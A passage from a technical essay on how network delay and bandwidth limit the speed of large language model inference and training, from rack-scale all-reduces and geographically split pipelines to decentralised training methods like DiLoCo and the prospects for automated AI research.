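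The same team then shortened the all-reduce itself. In the usual method, the chips wait for each other before the exchange, until all the data is ready, and again afterwards, so that no chip overwrites data another is still reading. For small messages, this waiting took up 32 to 62% of the time. Taneja and colleagues removed the second wait by alternating between two storage areas. They avoided most of the first by starting the exchange at once, checking afterwards whether all the data had been ready, and repeating the exchange if it hadn't. They also moved the addition into the switch. On eight chips, the time for an all-reduce fell from 5.11 to 2.44 microseconds. Llama 3.1 8B generated 18.6% more tokens per second, reaching roughly 830, and Qwen3.5-397B-17B generated 13.1% more.

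These changes have overtaken most of the numbers in Erdil's two models:

| Erdil's assumption | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The delay of an all-reduce grows with the number of chips | Almost constant within a linked rack |
| 8 chips per node | 72 chips in a linked rack |
| Fixed costs of 6.8 µs per all-reduce and 4 µs per multiplication | About 2.4 µs for a whole all-reduce on 4 or 8 chips, and one program start per forward pass |
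| 4 all-reduces per layer | 2 in common use |
| Chips can't read weights during an exchange | Fused programs fetch some of the next weights meanwhile |
| 3.3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth | 8 terabytes per second in a GB200 rack |

*Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) found that communication between chips can take 30 to 40% of the time per token. When a model extends beyond one group of linked chips, it also has to communicate between nodes. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) describes all-reduces of small messages between nodes as a severe bottleneck. Combining the results within each node before combining them between nodes made the operation up to 3.57 times as fast over InfiniBand for messages of 256 kilobytes to 2 megabytes. However, the links between nodes are still slower than those inside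 a rack, and each layer has to wait for them.

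## What changes when the machines are far apart?

Distance slows a single model far more than it reduces the total work scattered machines can do. Two chips that share every layer of a 70-billion-weight model run it no faster than one chip would once about 26 kilometres of fibre separate them. If each site instead holds a block of consecutive whole layers, the sites can be thousands of kilometres apart, but the model generates text at roughly the pace of speech. Guessing several tokens ahead speeds this up, and one experimental system that does so has reached about 30 tokens per second over the public internet, about a sixth of the speed of a closely related model in a data centre.

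### Delay by distance

Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which sets a minimum delay for any message sent by fibre. Real messages take longer because cables don't run in straight lines and every router on the way adds some delay. The table gives the minimum one-way delay for a straight cable and a rough typical one-way delay.

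| Link | Distance | Floor | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chips in a rack | 2 m | 0.01 µs | about 1 µs |
| Across a data centre | 500 m | 2.5 µs | 5–10 µs |
| Across a city | 30 km | 0.15 ms | 0.2–1 ms |
| London–Paris | 340 km | 1.7 ms | about 4 ms |
| New York–San Francisco | 4,100 km | 21 ms | 30–35 ms |
| New York–London | 5,600 km | 28 ms | about 35 ms |
| London–Sydney | 17,000 km | 85 ms | 120–140 ms |

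Inside a rack, nearly all the delay comes from the electronics, so better chips and software can still reduce it. Between New York and London, the cable accounts for about 80% of the delay. Hollow-core fibre, in which the light travels through air, would cut the cable's delay by about a third, to 19 milliseconds. That is close to the minimum possible, because light travels almost as fast in air as in a vacuum.

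Published figures are often round-trip times, which are about twice as long as the delays in the table.

### Splitting every layer between two sites

Distance slows tensor parallelism the most because the chips have to exchange results at every layer. Suppose two sites have one H100 chip each and split every layer of Llama 3 70B between them. If the whole model fit on one H100, which it doesn't, that chip would need 42.4 milliseconds per token to read all the weights. With two chips, each reads half the weights in 21.2 milliseconds.

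In return, the two sites have to exchange partial sums 160 times per token, twice for each of the 80 layers. Both send at the same moment, so each exchange takes one hop time, *t*. The split saves time only if

160 × *t* < 21.2 milliseconds

The hop time therefore has to be below about 0.13 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel some 26 kilometres through fibre. At that same hop time, the best number of chips in Erdil's formula for the token time falls to one.

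Beyond that distance, adding a second site slows the model down. At 1,000 kilometres, the exchanges alone take 800 milliseconds per token, and the model writes 1.2 tokens per second, compared with 24 on one chip. Between New York and London, each token would take over five seconds.

Faster hardware has to be closer together. A GB200 rack reads the weights in 0.24 milliseconds, so a second rack could save at most 0.12 milliseconds per token. The 160 exchanges per token would cancel that saving if each took 0.76 microseconds, which is how long a signal takes to travel through about 150 metres of fibre. Erdil notes that some models, such as Google's PaLM, compute the two halves of each layer side by side instead of in sequence, which can halve the number of exchanges. That would double the distance, but the second rack would still have to be on the same site.

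### Giving each site its own layers

In pipeline parallelism, a token crosses each link only once:

1. The first site runs the latest token through its own layers.
2. It sends the result, a list of several thousand numbers, to the second site, which runs it through the next layers and passes it on.
3. The last site calculates the probabilities for the next token, picks one and sends it back to the first site.
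4. The first site can then start on the new token.

With *N* sites, and with *W* / *B* again standing for the time one chip needs to read all the weights,

token time = *N* × *t* + *W* / *B*

The reading time is not divided by *N* because the sites work in turn.

If Llama 3 70B were split evenly across ten sites, each 20 milliseconds from the next, each token would take 200 milliseconds for the network hops and 42 milliseconds for reading the weights. The model would then write about 4 tokens per second, close to the 3.6 tokens per second of a person narrating a presentation. Ten 20-millisecond hops cover about 40,000 kilometres of fibre, roughly the Earth's circumference, so a model spread around the equator could write at speaking pace if the cables ran straight and the routers added no delay.

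Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) gives a similar calculation for two sites. With a delay of 100 milliseconds per hop, the two sites can't exceed 5 tokens per second, even if the computing takes no time. A single H100 could in theory reach 121 tokens per second with Llama 2 13B, which fits on it. But 100 milliseconds is long for one hop. Between New York and London, the limit would be about 14 tokens per second.

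Speculative decoding is much more useful here than inside a data centre, because one trip around the circuit can confirm several drafted tokens. In the ten-site example, checking five drafted tokens per circuit at an acceptance rate of 80% yields 3.4 tokens on average, which raises the speed from 4 to about 14 tokens per second. *Double* (2026) gives a formula that also includes the extra token the large model can supply when it accepts all five, which brings the results to 3.7 tokens per circuit and about 15 per second.

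These figures exclude drafting time. Llama 3 8B on an H100 takes about 5 milliseconds per token, or 24 milliseconds for five, which lowers the speed from 14 tokens per second to about 13. Longer drafts would help only a little, because at 80% acceptance a circuit yields at most about five tokens on average, however many the small model drafts. This limits the speed to 21 tokens per second.

*Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025) explains that if the sites check *k* drafted tokens together, they incur the network delay once instead of *k* times. This is the best case, because it assumes that the large model accepts every drafted token.

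Distance reduces total output less than it reduces serial speed. Each of the ten sites works for about 4 milliseconds of every 242 and could spend the rest on other requests. The main obstacle is memory for the KV caches. With Llama 2 13B, the cache for a single request of 4,096 tokens takes 3.35 gigabytes. More sites provide more memory, and so allow more requests at once, but each site also adds a hop. Prime Intellect calculates that lengthening a pipeline raises its maximum throughput only if a forward pass takes longer than one hop. It expects hops on public networks to take longer than forward passes, which often take under 20 milliseconds, so that short pipelines work better.

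### Why more bandwidth does not remove the delay

The time for one hop has two parts:

hop time = fixed delay + message size / bandwidth

The fixed delay consists of the signal's travel time and the processing along the way. *Speculation at a Distance* (2026), which analyses drafting on a local device and checking in a distant data centre, also separates this delay from the time needed to send the data. More bandwidth shortens only the sending time, which is already small for a single request. One token's data in GPT-3 takes up 24 kilobytes, which a link of 100 megabits per second sends in 2 milliseconds and a link ten times as fast sends in 0.2. If the fixed delay is 20 milliseconds, the faster link cuts the hop time from 22 to 20.2 milliseconds, and unlimited bandwidth would save only another 0.2.

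In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues tested the effects of bandwidth and delay separately. Their system, Petals, runs large models on computers that volunteers connect over the internet. They divided Llama 2 70B among three servers, each with a T4, a small data-centre GPU, and simulated different network links. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second left the speed at 2.29 tokens per second. Raising the round-trip time from under 5 to 100 milliseconds lowered the speed to 1.57 tokens per second.

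Each token then took 0.2 seconds longer. The formula predicts almost exactly this, because each token requires four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds: one from the user's computer to the first server, two between servers, and one back to the user.

Bandwidth matters more when many requests travel together. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran LLaMA-30B for 32 requests at once, which made each message about 416 kilobytes. They slowed down the links inside one cluster to imitate the internet. Sending a message took 269 milliseconds at 20 megabits per second and 7 milliseconds at 500. Increasing the bandwidth another 90 times, to 45 gigabits per second, only cut the time to 4 milliseconds. A cable between New York and London would add about 35 milliseconds at any bandwidth.

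Drafting also makes the messages larger, because each request sends a tree of possible continuations through the pipeline. On the 45-gigabit links, drafting raised total output from 104 to 117 tokens per second. At 250 megabits per second, it lowered total output from 95 to 75, even after the software had removed 60% of the candidates. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate a break-even bandwidth, below which their system switches drafting off. So drafting helps a single request over a long link, but it can slow down a large batch when bandwidth is low.

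Some of the data doesn't need to be sent. According to *Speculation at a Distance*, simple methods send the small model's probability for every token in the vocabulary. That is 256 kilobytes per drafted token for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens at two bytes per probability. Better methods send only the chosen token and its probability, and send the full list only if the token is rejected. Transfer time then becomes negligible, leaving mainly the round trip and the computing.

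### Measured speeds over the internet

In its most realistic test, Petals ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, on 14 personal and university servers across Europe and North America. The servers had mixed GPUs and connections of 100 to 1,000 megabits per second. The model wrote 0.83 tokens per second, about a quarter of the speed of speech. Borzunov and colleagues attribute the low speed partly to the slower hardware. On three A100 chips in one machine, BLOOM wrote 2.46 tokens per second, so their software was slow even without the internet.

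Someone with a single GPU can instead keep the weights in ordinary computer memory and load them onto the GPU for every token. For BLOOM, that could reach at most 0.18 tokens per second. Running the model over the internet was faster for these users, although much slower than running it in a data centre.

Volunteers' machines also drop out. If each message between servers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a text of 1,024 tokens sent through four servers has about a 2% chance of finishing without a failure. In a test with a small version of BLOOM, restarting after every failure cut the speed from 15.5 to 0.48 tokens per second. Petals avoids the restarts because the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each server, so a replacement server can rebuild the lost cache. Petals generated 7.76 tokens per second under the same conditions.

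Later systems mainly improved the scheduling. In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) keep each pipeline within one region and use as few sites per pipeline as possible, because every extra hop adds more time than it saves. They tested this with Qwen3-32B on seven consumer GPUs in data centres about 10 milliseconds apart. In the most favourable comparison, their system completed 0.40 requests per second, compared with 0.11 for an older system. They don't report the speed in tokens per second.

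Chen and colleagues ran LLaMA-30B on three GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada. Their system, BloomBee, produced 108 tokens per second across a batch of 32 requests, while Petals managed 89 on the same machines. Most of the gain came from splitting the batch into smaller groups, which let a GPU work on one group while the results for another were travelling. Each request still got only about 3.4 tokens per second. Chen and colleagues recommend such systems for jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as processing large collections of documents. Prime Intellect has used its own system similarly, to generate synthetic training data.

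Shard, an experimental project that runs a model with roughly 700 billion weights (descriptions give both 671 and 744 billion) on scattered GPUs, reached a much higher speed. Starlog's *Shard* reports that a plain pipeline wrote 1.87 tokens per second and the final version wrote 30. Adding a draft model with 9 billion weights at first raised the speed only to about 2 tokens per second. The largest gain came from sending each group of drafted tokens without waiting for the previous group to return. Faster software for the draft model then nearly doubled the speed.

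This method can beat the limit of one circuit per check, but it depends on long runs of correct guesses, so generation should be much slower for text that a small model can't predict well. Shard also handles only one request at a time and stops if any machine fails. The speed is the project's own figure.

Baseten's *How we built the fastest GLM 5 API* reports over 186 tokens per second for GLM-5, a close relative of the model that Shard runs. Both systems use speculative decoding, but Baseten's runs inside a data centre on better hardware, so distance explains only part of the sixfold difference in speed.

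| System and model | Machines and links | Tokens per second for one request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, Llama 2 70B | 3 T4 GPUs, round trip under 5 ms | 2.29 | Borzunov and colleagues |
| Petals, Llama 2 70B | 3 T4 GPUs, round trip 100 ms | 1.57 | Borzunov and colleagues |
| Petals, BLOOM 176B | 3 A100 GPUs, round trip 100 ms | 1.23 | Borzunov and colleagues |
| Petals, BLOOM 176B | 14 servers in Europe and North America | 0.83 | Borzunov and colleagues |
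| BloomBee, LLaMA-30B | 3 GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada | 3.4 | Chen and colleagues |
| Shard, about 700B, no drafting | Scattered GPUs | 1.87 | Starlog |
| Shard, about 700B, with drafting | Scattered GPUs | 30 | Starlog |

Drafting can also make use of distant data centres without splitting the large model between them. *WANSpec* (2026) notes that many regions lack the hardware for the largest models and proposes using their capacity for speculative decoding instead. Only the drafts then have to be sent between sites.

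### How long a delay feels to a fast mind

People hardly notice a delay of 35 milliseconds. A mind that thinks faster than a person has more thoughts in that time, so the same delay feels longer:

felt delay = real delay × speed-up

The speed-up is the inverse of the slowdown factor. At 1,000 times human speed, a delay of 100 milliseconds is equivalent to 100 seconds at human speed. The next table uses the minimum delays set by the speed of light in fibre.

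| Distance | Real delay | Felt at 10 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m, within a data centre | 0.5 µs | 5 µs | 0.5 ms | 0.5 s |
| 30 km, across a city | 0.15 ms | 1.5 ms | 0.15 s | 2.5 minutes |
| New York–London | 28 ms | 0.28 s | 28 s | 7.8 hours |

Nick Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that light is about a million times as fast as a jet plane, so to a mind sped up a millionfold, a message across the Atlantic would seem to take about as long as the flight does to a passenger. He expects very fast minds that work closely together to move to computers in the same building.

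Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) applies similar reasoning to a society of brain emulations, most of which run at about 1,000 times human speed. He expects them to live in a few very dense cities, partly because longer distances would make their conversations too slow.

A simple calculation supports both. People in conversation react to each other within about 0.2 seconds. If a signal's round trip must feel shorter than that to two minds, the maximum distance between them is 20,000 kilometres divided by their speed-up. At 1,000 times human speed the limit is 20 kilometres, the size of a city, and at a million times it is 20 metres, the size of a building.

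The parts of one mind need to be closer together than two minds in conversation need to be. Bostrom calculates how large a system can be if a signal must make the round trip between any two parts within 10 milliseconds. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, which limits a biological brain to about 60 centimetres across. An electronic system could be about 1,000 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet. If signals in an electronic mind running faster than a human one have to arrive proportionally sooner, its maximum diameter is 1,000 kilometres divided by the speed-up, or 1 kilometre at 1,000 times human speed and 1 metre at a million times.

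Anders Sandberg examined the largest possible computers in a 1999 paper on "Jupiter brains", machines the size of a planet or larger. He concluded that their designers would have to balance size against internal delay while working within limits on energy and heat. Light takes almost half a second to cross Jupiter. To a machine thinking a million times faster than a human, that delay would feel like more than five days, so its distant regions would have to work largely on their own.

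### Objections to the size limit

Bostrom's 10-millisecond rule is too strict for a mind that doesn't need constant contact between all its parts. Designers could keep most of the traffic local and have distant parts exchange only conclusions, so the mind could be far larger than the rule allows. But those conclusions would arrive late, and the mind might behave more like a team than like one person. The rule is therefore best understood as a limit on how tightly a large, fast mind can be integrated.

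A fast mind also doesn't have to experience the wait. An emulation could pause until the reply arrives or do other work in the meantime, but the reply would take just as long to arrive. A negotiation that needs 1,000 exchanges between New York and London would still take at least 56 seconds, however fast the negotiators think. Distance matters much less if each side can work for a long time before it needs an answer.

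Heat may limit fast minds before distance does. If a mind's power use grows in proportion to its speed and its diameter has to shrink by the same factor, its power per unit of volume rises with the fourth power of the speed-up. A brain uses 20 watts, and by Erdil's earlier estimate an H100 uses 35 times as much for the same arithmetic. At a millionfold speed-up, such hardware would need 700 megawatts inside a sphere 1 metre across, or about 1,300 watts per cubic centimetre. That is more than bare desktop silicon would give off if it were packed with no room for cooling. At 100,000 times human speed, the figure would be about 0.13 watts per cubic centimetre. The calculation relies on a very uncertain estimate of how much computing a brain does, but because of the fourth power, even a hundredfold error would change the maximum speed-up only about threefold.

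The same problem affects the claim that computers could think two million times faster than people because their signals travel two million times faster than those in nerves. That speedup would require a machine about as small as a brain in which signal travel is the only cause of delay, but signal travel causes very little of the delay in today's AI racks.

Current AI systems are also far too slow for communication delays to confine them to one city. The fastest widely used models of 2026 write at up to 27 times Steinhardt's estimate of the speed of human inner speech. At that rate, a delay of 100 milliseconds is equivalent to 2.7 seconds for a human, and two such systems could converse without a noticeable pause when about 740 kilometres apart.

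## Does delay between machines limit how capable AI becomes?

Delay between machines does not limit the capability of AI today, and other limits will probably matter sooner. Training a model takes hundreds of thousands of sequential steps, and the chips exchange results in every step, so there is a maximum amount of training that fits into a few months. A 2024 calculation put that maximum near 2 × 10^31 arithmetic operations, about 40,000 times as many as the largest known training run of 2025. Sites thousands of kilometres apart can train one model together if they do enough work between exchanges. When many copies of a model do research as a team, message delay is negligible, and their progress depends more on how much of the work has to happen in sequence and how long the experiments take.

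### Why training needs constant exchange

A model learns in steps, each of which changes its weights slightly. Developers usually spread a step over many chips by data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model:

1. Each group processes its own share of a batch of text.
2. It calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight so that the model predicts that text better.
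3. The groups average their gradients in an all-reduce.
4. Every group changes its weights according to the average, so all copies stay identical.

Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so it can't begin until the machines have finished exchanging results. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, needed about 235,000 steps. The chips within a group also have to exchange results at every layer, just as they do when a model writes text. Each step therefore takes a minimum amount of time, so a deadline for the whole run limits the number of steps, however many chips the developer buys.

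A larger batch gets more training out of each step, but only up to a point. The gradient is an estimate from a sample of text, and once the sample is large enough, more text barely improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, use a formula from earlier research:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + *c* / *b*)

Here *b* is the batch size and *c* is the critical batch size, at which a step makes half of the maximum progress. A batch of 10*c* takes ten times as much computing as a batch of *c* but only raises the progress to 91% of the maximum.

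### The latency barrier

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the largest run that anyone could finish in three months with the technology of 2024. They assumed a batch of 4 million tokens and a model with 100 blocks, each with two matrix multiplications in sequence. They allowed 9 microseconds per multiplication, including the exchange between chips. The limit follows from simple arithmetic:

1. Each step runs through the blocks forwards and then backwards. That takes 400 multiplications in sequence, or 3.6 milliseconds.
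2. Three months therefore have room for about 2.2 billion steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can learn from 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
4. A common rule for the best use of computing power is 20 training tokens per weight, which gives a model with 430 trillion weights.
5. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, for a total of 2.2 × 10^31.

In a run of this size, many of the chips would be idle much of the time. To keep them busy, the developer has to cut each batch into small pieces and send them through the layers one after another, which makes each step take three times as long. That leaves time for a third as many tokens, enough to train a model a third as large. The largest efficient run is therefore a ninth the size, roughly 2.5 × 10^30 operations.

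Bandwidth causes trouble much earlier. In simulations of ordinary H100 clusters, efficiency fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain at about 2 × 10^28 operations. Past that point, extra chips still add throughput, though less and less of it. At the latency barrier they add nothing. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that specialised high-bandwidth links, already on sale in 2024, could extend efficient training to about 10^30 operations. Their simulations also show how much faster links would help:

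| H100 cluster | Largest efficient three-month run (operations) |
|---|---|
| Standard links | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10^29 |
| Links between all chips as fast as those inside a node | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both changes | 5 × 10^31 |

Cutting the delays alone allows a training run 5 times as large, and raising the bandwidth alone allows one 20 times as large. Doing both allows one 2,500 times as large, because when only one is improved, the other soon becomes the limit. But a tenfold cut in delay may be unrealistic, because an exchange between chips would then take only a few times as long as a chip needs to fetch data from its own memory.

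### How close the largest runs are

According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the largest training run at the time was xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The largest runs were then growing about fivefold a year. If that has continued, the largest run of 2026 used around 2.5 × 10^27 operations, an eighth of the amount at which ordinary H100 clusters lose efficiency. On the same trend, developers would pass that threshold in late 2027 and reach the latency barrier in about 2032.

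Money may run out first. At the rental prices of September 2024, a run of 10^30 operations would have cost over a trillion dollars.

The barrier could also turn out to be much higher. A larger batch lets the model learn from more tokens in the same number of steps, and more tokens support a larger model, so doubling the batch raises the barrier fourfold. In general,

largest run ∝ (batch size × duration / (number of layers × delay))²

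DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was about 16 times the 4 million tokens that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. With batches of that size, the barrier would rise about 250-fold, to more than 5 × 10^33 operations. Epoch AI extrapolates from newer research that a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens would allow batches of 1.1 billion tokens.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also tested a scenario in which the critical batch size grows quickly with the size of the run, which raised the threshold for efficient training from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33. They considered this scenario rather optimistic, but the batch sizes used since then suggest that their baseline was too low. The lower threshold is therefore better read as a cautious lower estimate than as a hard limit.

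Shallower models would also help, since halving the number of layers raises the barrier fourfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on how much ability a wider, shallower model would lose. Mixture-of-experts models lower the barrier. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, using one in 16 experts for each token lowers it by a factor of 16, unless the design also allows larger batches.

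### Ordinary training over long distances

Distance slows training much less than it slows text generation. A model whose layers are split between two sites needs 160 exchanges for every token it generates, but data parallelism between sites needs only one per training step, and a step can last several seconds.

Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The model would have 72 trillion weights and learn from 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, training would take 1.8 million steps, and each step would have to take about 4.8 seconds for the run to finish in 100 days. A signal would take only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the gradients would take about another 200 milliseconds, even with links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a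 large transatlantic cable. Together, these delays would lengthen the run by at most 5%. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

The design depends on the large batch. With 4 million tokens per batch, the same data would take 500 million steps, and each could last only 17 milliseconds, which is less time than a signal needs to travel between machines.

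Nobody has built this network, but companies have tried smaller versions. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several neighbouring data-centre buildings, and in 2025 Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects companies to spread a training run over distant sites only when they can't get enough power in one place.

### Local-update training

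Data parallelism over the ordinary internet is far too slow for training a large model. Epoch AI calculates that with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years. Nearly all of that time would be spent transmitting data rather than on network delay.

Local-update training makes such runs possible by exchanging results less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023:

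1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, often between 30 and 500.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones to find how far each weight has moved.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. They apply the average to the old weights, with some momentum, so that changes that recur from round to round build up.
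6. All sites begin the next round from the resulting weights.

With 100 steps per round, the sites exchange results 100 times less often, but they learn somewhat less from the same computing. Their copies of the model drift apart during a round, and the average of these copies differs slightly from the update that one large batch would have produced. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss as the method's central limitation. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5, so eight sites achieve about as much as 5.3 would without the loss. If that trend simply continued to 10,000 sites, the factor would be 6.

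Later methods reduce the remaining waits. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time while training continues, so the links never carry the whole model at once. SparseLoCo, the method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), shrinks the messages by having each site send only the 64 largest of every 4,096 differences. Each difference sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which makes the message 146 times smaller than the full list at 32 bits per number. The site adds what it left out to the next round's differences, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

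*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes another successor, which removes the need for sites to wait for each other. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups of chips are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends the result back while all the groups keep training. With eight groups, a model with 5 billion weights averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% after ordinary training. The results were also close at 2 and 9 billion weights, but much larger models may behave differently.

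This matters for very large clusters, even those on one site, because their chips fail often. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year, one fails every 26 seconds. In a simulation of such a cluster, the new method spent 88% of its computing time on useful work. Ordinary training reached 58% if it could drop the failed chips and continue, and 27% if it couldn't.

The method also made good use of chips that were available only part of the time. Douillard and colleagues quadrupled the number of groups, from 4 to 16, for half of the work in a run. This cut the run time to 62% of what it had been, which is about the best possible, since doing half the work four times as fast would cut it to 62.5%. With the same additions, ordinary training took 80% as long as before.

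### The largest runs over separate sites

The table lists large runs and tests over separate sites. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Run | Weights | Sites or nodes | Links | Work between exchanges | Time spent training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | up to 14 | internet | 100 steps, 38 min | 82.1% | Lidin and colleagues |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | – | internet | 1 step | – | Lidin and colleagues |
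| Nvidia's test, 2025 | 340 billion | 2 | – | 1 step | – | Epoch AI |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | up to 20 | 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up | 30 steps, 20 min | 94.5% | Lidin and colleagues |
| Google's test, 2026 | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2–5 Gb/s | – | – | Douillard |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join. A program checked whether each contribution improved the model on the data assigned to its sender, and rejected poor or copied work. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round. They trained for 20 minutes, then exchanged results in 70 seconds. INTELLECT-1 needed 8.3 minutes per exchange for a model a seventh of the size, so Covenant-72B's smaller messages made a large difference.

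The 94.5% figure accounts for time lost to waiting but not for learning lost because the copies drift apart. Comparisons with other models are only a rough guide to that loss. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. But LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 and was trained on different data, with nearly twice as many tokens.

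*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that in Google's test, training across four US regions was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The test used the kind of links that data centres can already get without building a new network.

Training runs over the internet remain small. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth as many as training Grok 4. Epoch AI found that internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as the largest runs in data centres. At those rates, they would need about five years to catch up. Epoch AI doubts that they will do so this decade, because their organisers would have to gather an enormous number of chips, which it sees as a greater obstacle than slow connections.

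### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason and carry out tasks, tolerates delay better than training on existing text does. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, and a machine can make an attempt without exchanging data with other sites.

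The results are also small, at about 40 kilobytes for an answer of 10,000 tokens. The new weights sent back to the machines are far larger. For a model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each, they total 64 gigabytes and take almost nine minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. But the machines don't have to wait for them, because in asynchronous reinforcement learning they can keep working with a version of the model that is often two to five updates old.

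Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 nodes contributed attempts, and producing those attempts took four times as much computing as updating the weights.

Training can work around slow network links more easily than slow attempts at a task. When a model learns from long projects, the length of each attempt limits how many rounds of training fit before a deadline. Accepting attempts made by versions of the model up to five updates old raises that limit at most fivefold. For such models, serial speed therefore limits training much more than the network does.

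### Many copies on one project

Even if no single system can become more capable, a developer can put many copies to work on the same problem. The delay between machines hardly matters, because messages take much longer to write than to travel. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes 78 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token message takes 13 seconds to write and then about 0.035 seconds to get from New York to London.

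The time the copies need depends on their own speed and on how far the work can be divided. Let *W* be the total work in person-days, *C* the longest chain of dependent steps, also in person-days, *N* the number of copies and *s* their slowdown factor. Without any time for coordination,

time ≥ *s* × max(*C*, *W* / *N*)

If a project takes 1,000 person-days of work, and its longest chain of tasks that must be done in order takes 50 of them, twenty people can finish it in 50 days at best. AI copies with a slowdown factor of 10 need at least 500 days, even if there are a million of them. Copies with a factor of 0.2 could finish in 10 days.

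Coordination adds to the delay, and slow copies also coordinate slowly. Suppose 1,000 copies work in groups of ten, with a coordinator for each group and two more levels of coordinators above. A finding may have to pass up through three levels and back down through three. If a person would need 20 minutes at each level to read one report and write the next, people would take two hours. Copies with a slowdown factor of 10 would take 20 hours, plus less than a second for signals to travel through the cables.

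Whether a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower than a single agent. These scores measure quality rather than speed, and the teams were small, but the results suggest that a developer can't make up for slow copies just by adding more of them. Research contains both kinds of work. A team can test many ideas at once, but it often needs the results before it can decide what to try next.

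### Would experiments hold back automated AI research?

The dispute about serial work is sharpest over AI research, because AI systems that speed it up could help build more capable successors. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI systems can do all of this research, companies could soon run far more of them than there are leading human researchers. Better software might then produce dramatically more capable systems within months, without additional chips.

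Forethought considers two main obstacles. A fixed number of chips limits throughput, because researchers can run only so many experiments at once. Each new generation of models may also take months to train, a serial delay that extra researchers can't shorten directly.

Sceptics consider these obstacles decisive. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, six of thinking and programming and four of waiting for experiments. If AI copies did all the thinking and programming instantly, the experiments would still take four weeks, so by Amdahl's law the project would speed up only 2.5 times. And if a thousand times as many researchers shared the same chips, each would have a thousandth as much computing for experiments, or less, because running the copies also takes chips.

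Forethought replies that better software makes both experiments and training cheaper. It estimates that the efficiency of training language models has doubled about every six months. After one doubling, developers could repeat a three-month training run in six weeks, and after two in three weeks. If every generation took half as long to train as the last, any number of generations would fit into six months:

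90 + 45 + 22.5 + … < 180 days

It would be a long time before delay between chips prevented this. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate a minimum of 3.6 milliseconds per step, and at that speed DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 training steps would take 14 minutes. Such runs take weeks because developers have a limited number of chips, and more efficient software eases that shortage.

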